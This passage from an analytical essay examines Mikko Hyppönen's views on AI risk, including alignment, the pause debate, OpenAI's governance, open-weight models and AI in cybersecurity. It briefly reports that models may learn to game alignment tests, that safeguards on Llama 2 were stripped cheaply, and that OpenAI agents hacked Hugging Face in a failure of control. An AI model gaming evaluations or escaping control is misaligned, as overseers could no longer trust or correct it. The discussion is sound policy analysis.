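The most interesting argument against him is that letting AI own property could make it safer. In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and a capable AI with different goals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better if neither attacked, but each has reason to strike first in case the other does. If the AI can own things and make enforceable contracts, both sides gain from trading year after year and would lose that income in a war. The argument is plausible for machines about as powerful as people, but Hyppönen's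 example is a machine far more powerful than people. His caution is safer in that case, because such a machine would have less to gain from trade and could break its contracts without much fear of a court.

### Disclosure and shared interests

Hyppönen also wants people to know when they are dealing with a machine. He told Forcepoint that he liked a rule in the drafts of the EU's AI Act that would require companies to tell people they are talking to an AI when this isn't obvious. His example was a tech support engineer called Jack who turns out not to be human. Two months earlier, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari had made a similar proposal, and he also wanted to deny bots freedom of speech (Fortune, 2023).

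Article 50 of the AI Act has made this rule binding since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Some systems that the police use against crime are exempt. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

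This rule will help customers who call a support line, but it does little about superintelligence. Criminals will ignore it, and a machine that could outwit everyone might persuade people even if they knew it was a machine.

His main remedy for losing control is alignment. The things people are building "must have an understanding of humanity and share its long-term interests", he told TNW in January 2024. Understanding is the easier requirement, since language models have already learned a great deal about people from what people write. Getting a machine to share their interests is harder, and understanding doesn't ensure it, since a good con artist also understands his victims very well. Hyppönen chose well in naming humanity rather than the machine's owner, since this would also protect people from a bad owner. But people disagree about their long-term interests, and he doesn't say who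 would decide what they are.

He also doesn't say how anyone would train a machine to have this goal, or check that the training had worked. Because he has rejected prohibition as a solution, a great deal depends on having such a method. The companies don't have a reliable one either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to game them.

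## How does he weigh AI's benefits against its risks?

Hyppönen told TNW in January 2024 that the upside of AI is "bigger than anything ever" and that the downside is too.

Hyppönen had listed the benefits on a slide for his TROOPERS keynote the year before: a superhuman intelligence would cure cancer, fix the climate, end poverty and hunger, and settle people on other planets. Some of these goals depend on intelligence more than others. Nobody knows how to cure most advanced cancers, so a machine that understood biology better than any scientist could make an enormous difference. But farmers already grow enough food for everyone, and people go hungry mainly because of war and poverty. A superintelligence might help by making food and energy extremely cheap, though governments could still keep them from people.

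Hyppönen calls both the benefits and the risks the biggest ever, but that doesn't settle which is bigger or how likely each is. Suppose a good outcome brings benefit *B*, a bad one does harm *H*, and the bad one has probability *p*. Building the machine is worthwhile on average if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *H*, or equivalently if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the benefit and harm are equally large, any risk under 50 per cent is acceptable. If the harm is nine times as large, the risk has to be under 10 per cent. Hyppönen has not put a number on any of the three. He came closest at Sphere in 2023, when a reporter from The Cyber Express remarked that people had often decided badly in the past and he answered, "I am an optimist and I believe this time we will get ...".

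### Benefits come with harms

In his 2024 keynote at Sphere, Hyppönen said that nobody can choose only a technology's benefits. "We will get the downsides if we like them or not", he said, according to SC Media UK. One of his examples was encryption, where the same mathematics protects both bank transfers and criminals' messages.

The rule is true, but people can still change the balance of benefits and harms. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and people did not have to give up refrigerators. Hyppönen would probably agree, since he has spent his career reducing the harms of computers.

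He told heise online at the same conference that AI would make many people unhappy, as every technological revolution had. He said of the Industrial Revolution, "but I think we're all glad it happened", because machines now do the work that once took muscles. He also noted that one Nvidia processor draws 700 watts, as much as a vacuum cleaner, and runs day and night. That comes to about 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year, but he thought the result seemed worth the electricity.

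Most people who are glad the Industrial Revolution happened are not the ones who suffered through it. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Those workers' great-grandchildren got most of the benefit. Some of the harm continues today, because industry damaged the climate that Hyppönen wants AI to fix.

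The comparison with the Industrial Revolution works reasonably well for lost jobs and a few bad decades, which later generations can recover from, but not for harm that nobody can undo. If a superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no later generations, and if a dictatorship used one to make itself permanent, they would have little to be glad about. People can only look back on revolutions they survived, so a good record so far is weak evidence about a technology that might be the exception. Hyppönen himself says that AI's downside is bigger than anything before it, which makes the Industrial Revolution too small a precedent.

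### Why he opposed a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hyppönen opposed a pause at Sphere two months later. The Cyber Express paraphrased him as saying that a halt would only give adversaries a chance to advance and exploit the technology. The reporter, who openly admired him and called him "legendary", didn't quote him directly, so his position may have been more qualified. He expected regulation to catch up instead, and pointed to the EU's work on its AI Act.

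When someone asked about hostile countries, he replied that nobody was as advanced as OpenAI, and that a totalitarian regime with AGI would be catastrophic. The first claim weakens his case against a short pause, because if OpenAI was well ahead, it could have stopped for six months and kept some of its lead. Adversaries are the strongest reason not to pause when they are close behind, but that is also when a developer is most tempted to skip safety work.

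The race to build AGI can itself be the danger, as a simple example shows. Suppose two equally matched companies are competing to build it. The winner's machine has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the company worked carefully, and a 20 per cent chance if it hurried. If only one company hurries, it wins nine times out of ten. Each company's chances of winning without a catastrophe, which is what it wants, are as follows.

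| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| **Company hurries** | 72% | 40% |

Each side does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry. Each then has a 40 per cent chance of the result it wants, instead of 47.5 per cent if neither hurried, and everyone else faces four times the risk of catastrophe.

The example supports Hyppönen's case against a pause by one company, which would drop from 40 per cent to 9.5. It also supports the letter's proposal for a verifiable pause by all the main developers, which governments would impose if the developers refused. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether rivals can check on each other. Large training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than lines of code. But a government that wanted to cheat could hide some of them, and the letter didn't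 explain how inspectors would get into a Chinese data centre.

Delay also does harm, and Hyppönen could have made his case stronger here. Cancer kills almost ten million people a year. If superintelligence would cure it, a six-month delay would mean nearly five million more deaths. But about 8.2 billion people are alive, so a pause that lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.06 percentage points would save about as many lives on average. Nobody can measure a change that small. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on what researchers would do with the time, and six months is not long for a problem nobody knows how to solve.

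OpenAI itself expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" in its Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow the most advanced AI development where necessary, according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don't expect market debut to be imminent*. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had filed for a stock market listing.

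### Why he trusted OpenAI

Hyppönen said at Sphere in 2023 that if anyone came close to AGI, OpenAI should lead the work. He gave four reasons on a slide for TROOPERS that summer. OpenAI would stop and help another organisation that got close to AGI first. It capped investors' returns "so that money doesn't override safety". A nonprofit owned it and could overrule the other shareholders, and the biggest investor had no seat on the board. He was sensible to rely on rules and ownership, which outsiders can check, instead of the leaders' good character.

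The promise to stop came from OpenAI's Charter and was narrower than the slide made it sound. OpenAI had promised to help only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", on terms to be settled case by case. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman left the promise out of *Our principles* (2026), which he published in April. He wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) pointed out the omission at the time. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June, but in its public policy agenda (2026) that month, it said the new principles guided its work.

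The old promise would have been awkward for OpenAI to keep. If Shane Legg of Google DeepMind is right, a minimal form of AGI is already close enough to meet the two-year condition in OpenAI's Charter. His definition of AGI is less demanding than the Charter's, and OpenAI could dispute that DeepMind is the safety-conscious project it had in mind. Still, this is roughly the situation the Charter described, and OpenAI is competing with DeepMind as hard as ever.

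In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. A limit that high mattered only if the company became extremely valuable, as it might by building AGI. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured on 28 October 2025, and all shareholders now hold ordinary stock that grows in value with the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company was worth around $1 trillion by the time it filed to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026).

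A nonprofit still controls OpenAI, at least on paper. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, stressed the nonprofit's control when he announced the restructuring in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held only 26 per cent of the company after the change, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the foundation can also veto the release of new models under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

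It is less clear whether the Foundation would use these powers. At the restructuring, seven of its eight directors also sat on the board of the company they were meant to oversee. OpenAI said a second director would leave the company's board within a year. The Foundation's stake was worth more than $180 billion after a funding round in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, and holding back a profitable model would reduce the value of that stake. The nonprofit's board has also had a major decision reversed before. In November 2023, a few months after Hyppönen's talk, it dismissed Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

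Hyppönen's remaining reason has held up best. Microsoft was still the largest investor at the end of 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and none of the directors OpenAI lists represents it. Even without a board seat, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032, according to Fortune (2025).

Hyppönen described OpenAI's arrangements fairly in 2023, except that he left out the condition on its promise. But he mistakenly treated those arrangements as fixed. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, as Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. A case against pausing that relies on the right company staying ahead is much weaker if that company can change the arrangements that gave people reason to trust it.

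### The turn to ordinary crime

By Sphere in 2024 Hyppönen was talking about AI differently. He told heise online that AI escaping human control was "not really something I'm very concerned about". He was much more worried about deepfakes, automated scams that reach thousands of victims at once, and malware written by language models. He also named attack campaigns that run without human operators, and AI that finds zero-days, software flaws that attackers can use before the maker has a fix.

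This is better read as a ranking by urgency than as a reversal. He had given TNW the same five worries in January 2024, in the interview where he made his remark about the upside and the downside, and he still called containing AI important. His emphasis did change, though. He said he was hearing less discussion of AI "going crazy" than a year earlier, but that isn't evidence that the danger had shrunk.

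Bill Gates ranked the risks the same way in October 2026. He said in Digital Journal's *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat* (2026) that the risk of AI getting out of control was still years away and that "bad people" using existing systems were the immediate concern. The two dangers can overlap, as they did when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which was both a cyberattack and a failure of control.

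Another weakness of ranking dangers by date is that some problems take a long time to solve. In 2019 Hyppönen thought superhuman intelligence could arrive as early as 2039. If alignment takes fifteen years to work out, people needed to start worrying about it by 2024.

Some of the shorter-term risks he listed were also forecasts. By January 2024 he had seen only three financial scams that used convincing deepfakes, and at Sphere that year he doubted claims about how much harm deepfakes had done.

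### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, make several of these risks worse. Hyppönen's team had found three computer worms that used an OpenAI model to rewrite their code for every new victim, which made them hard to detect. He told TNW that OpenAI could cut off the worms' access because the model ran on its computers, but that nobody could do so if the criminals had their own copy.

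He told heise online that he loves open-source software but saw no solution to the removal of safeguards. He suggested a hybrid in which people could change most of the system but not the safeguards, which would run online, though he wasn't sure it would work. It probably wouldn't, since anyone with the complete model could run it without the online part. He also doubted that licences would help, because many of the models criminals used were based on Meta's Llama and "criminals don't care about the license".

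Research has largely supported him. A model usually learns to refuse harmful requests late in training, and a little more training can undo this. In 2023, researchers at Palisade stripped the safeguards from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. In 2025, a team including EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute offered a partial remedy by removing texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing material, although it could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt. The method is less suited to hacking, because a model must be able to recognize a security flaw to repair it.

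Hyppönen's own fears support the best argument for open models. He worries about moguls and totalitarian governments controlling AGI, and closed models leave the most capable systems with a few companies. Publishing a model's weights spreads that power, but it can't be undone if the model turns out to be dangerous. His preference for closed models made more sense when he could give four reasons to trust the leading company.

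### Are defenders ahead?

Hyppönen was more optimistic at Black Hat in August 2025. He called AI "one of the few fields where defenders are ahead of the attackers", as quoted in IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries*. He said language models had found so many zero-days that he was "already losing count". Ian Paterson, who runs the security company Plurilock, told the same reporter that attackers had the advantage because they have no compliance department to slow them down.

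At Sphere in 2024, Hyppönen said defenders were ahead because security companies had automated their work and attackers hadn't. But he allowed that defenders might find out tomorrow that the advantage was gone. He was still fairly optimistic in an undated 2026 interview, ICTbusiness' *In the Age of AI, Drones and Ubiquitous Software*, where he said attackers seemed slightly behind. He called models that find unknown flaws faster than people "great and awful at the same time".

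Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start in April 2026. Anthropic withheld it from the public and let selected companies use it to find flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. Within six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 23,000 across over 1,000 open-source projects, according to *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026). That is about 550 a day, and somebody has to check and repair each one. When Anthropic announced the model, over 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

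In May, in Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the American security expert Bruce Schneier expected defenders to win in the long run, because AI would find and fix flaws before software shipped. He expected more danger in the short run, because finding and exploiting a flaw seemed easier than finding and fixing it, and many devices never get updates. He also thought Anthropic's head start wouldn't last, since another company had already reproduced its published results with smaller, cheaper models. By October Microsoft was warning that AI gave attackers a head start, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*. Microsoft sells security products, so it benefits when people are alarmed, much as Hyppönen's old employer did.

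Keeping Mythos from the public also held attackers back less than it seemed to. According to Schneier on Security, the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, was comparable in capability. Microsoft's warning covered intrusions that AI carries out autonomously. Hyppönen attributed the defenders' lead to attackers still working by hand, which is no longer a safe assumption.

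His claim was reasonable in August 2025. In late 2026 it still holds for finding flaws, at least where defenders get the best models first, but it is doubtful for security as a whole.
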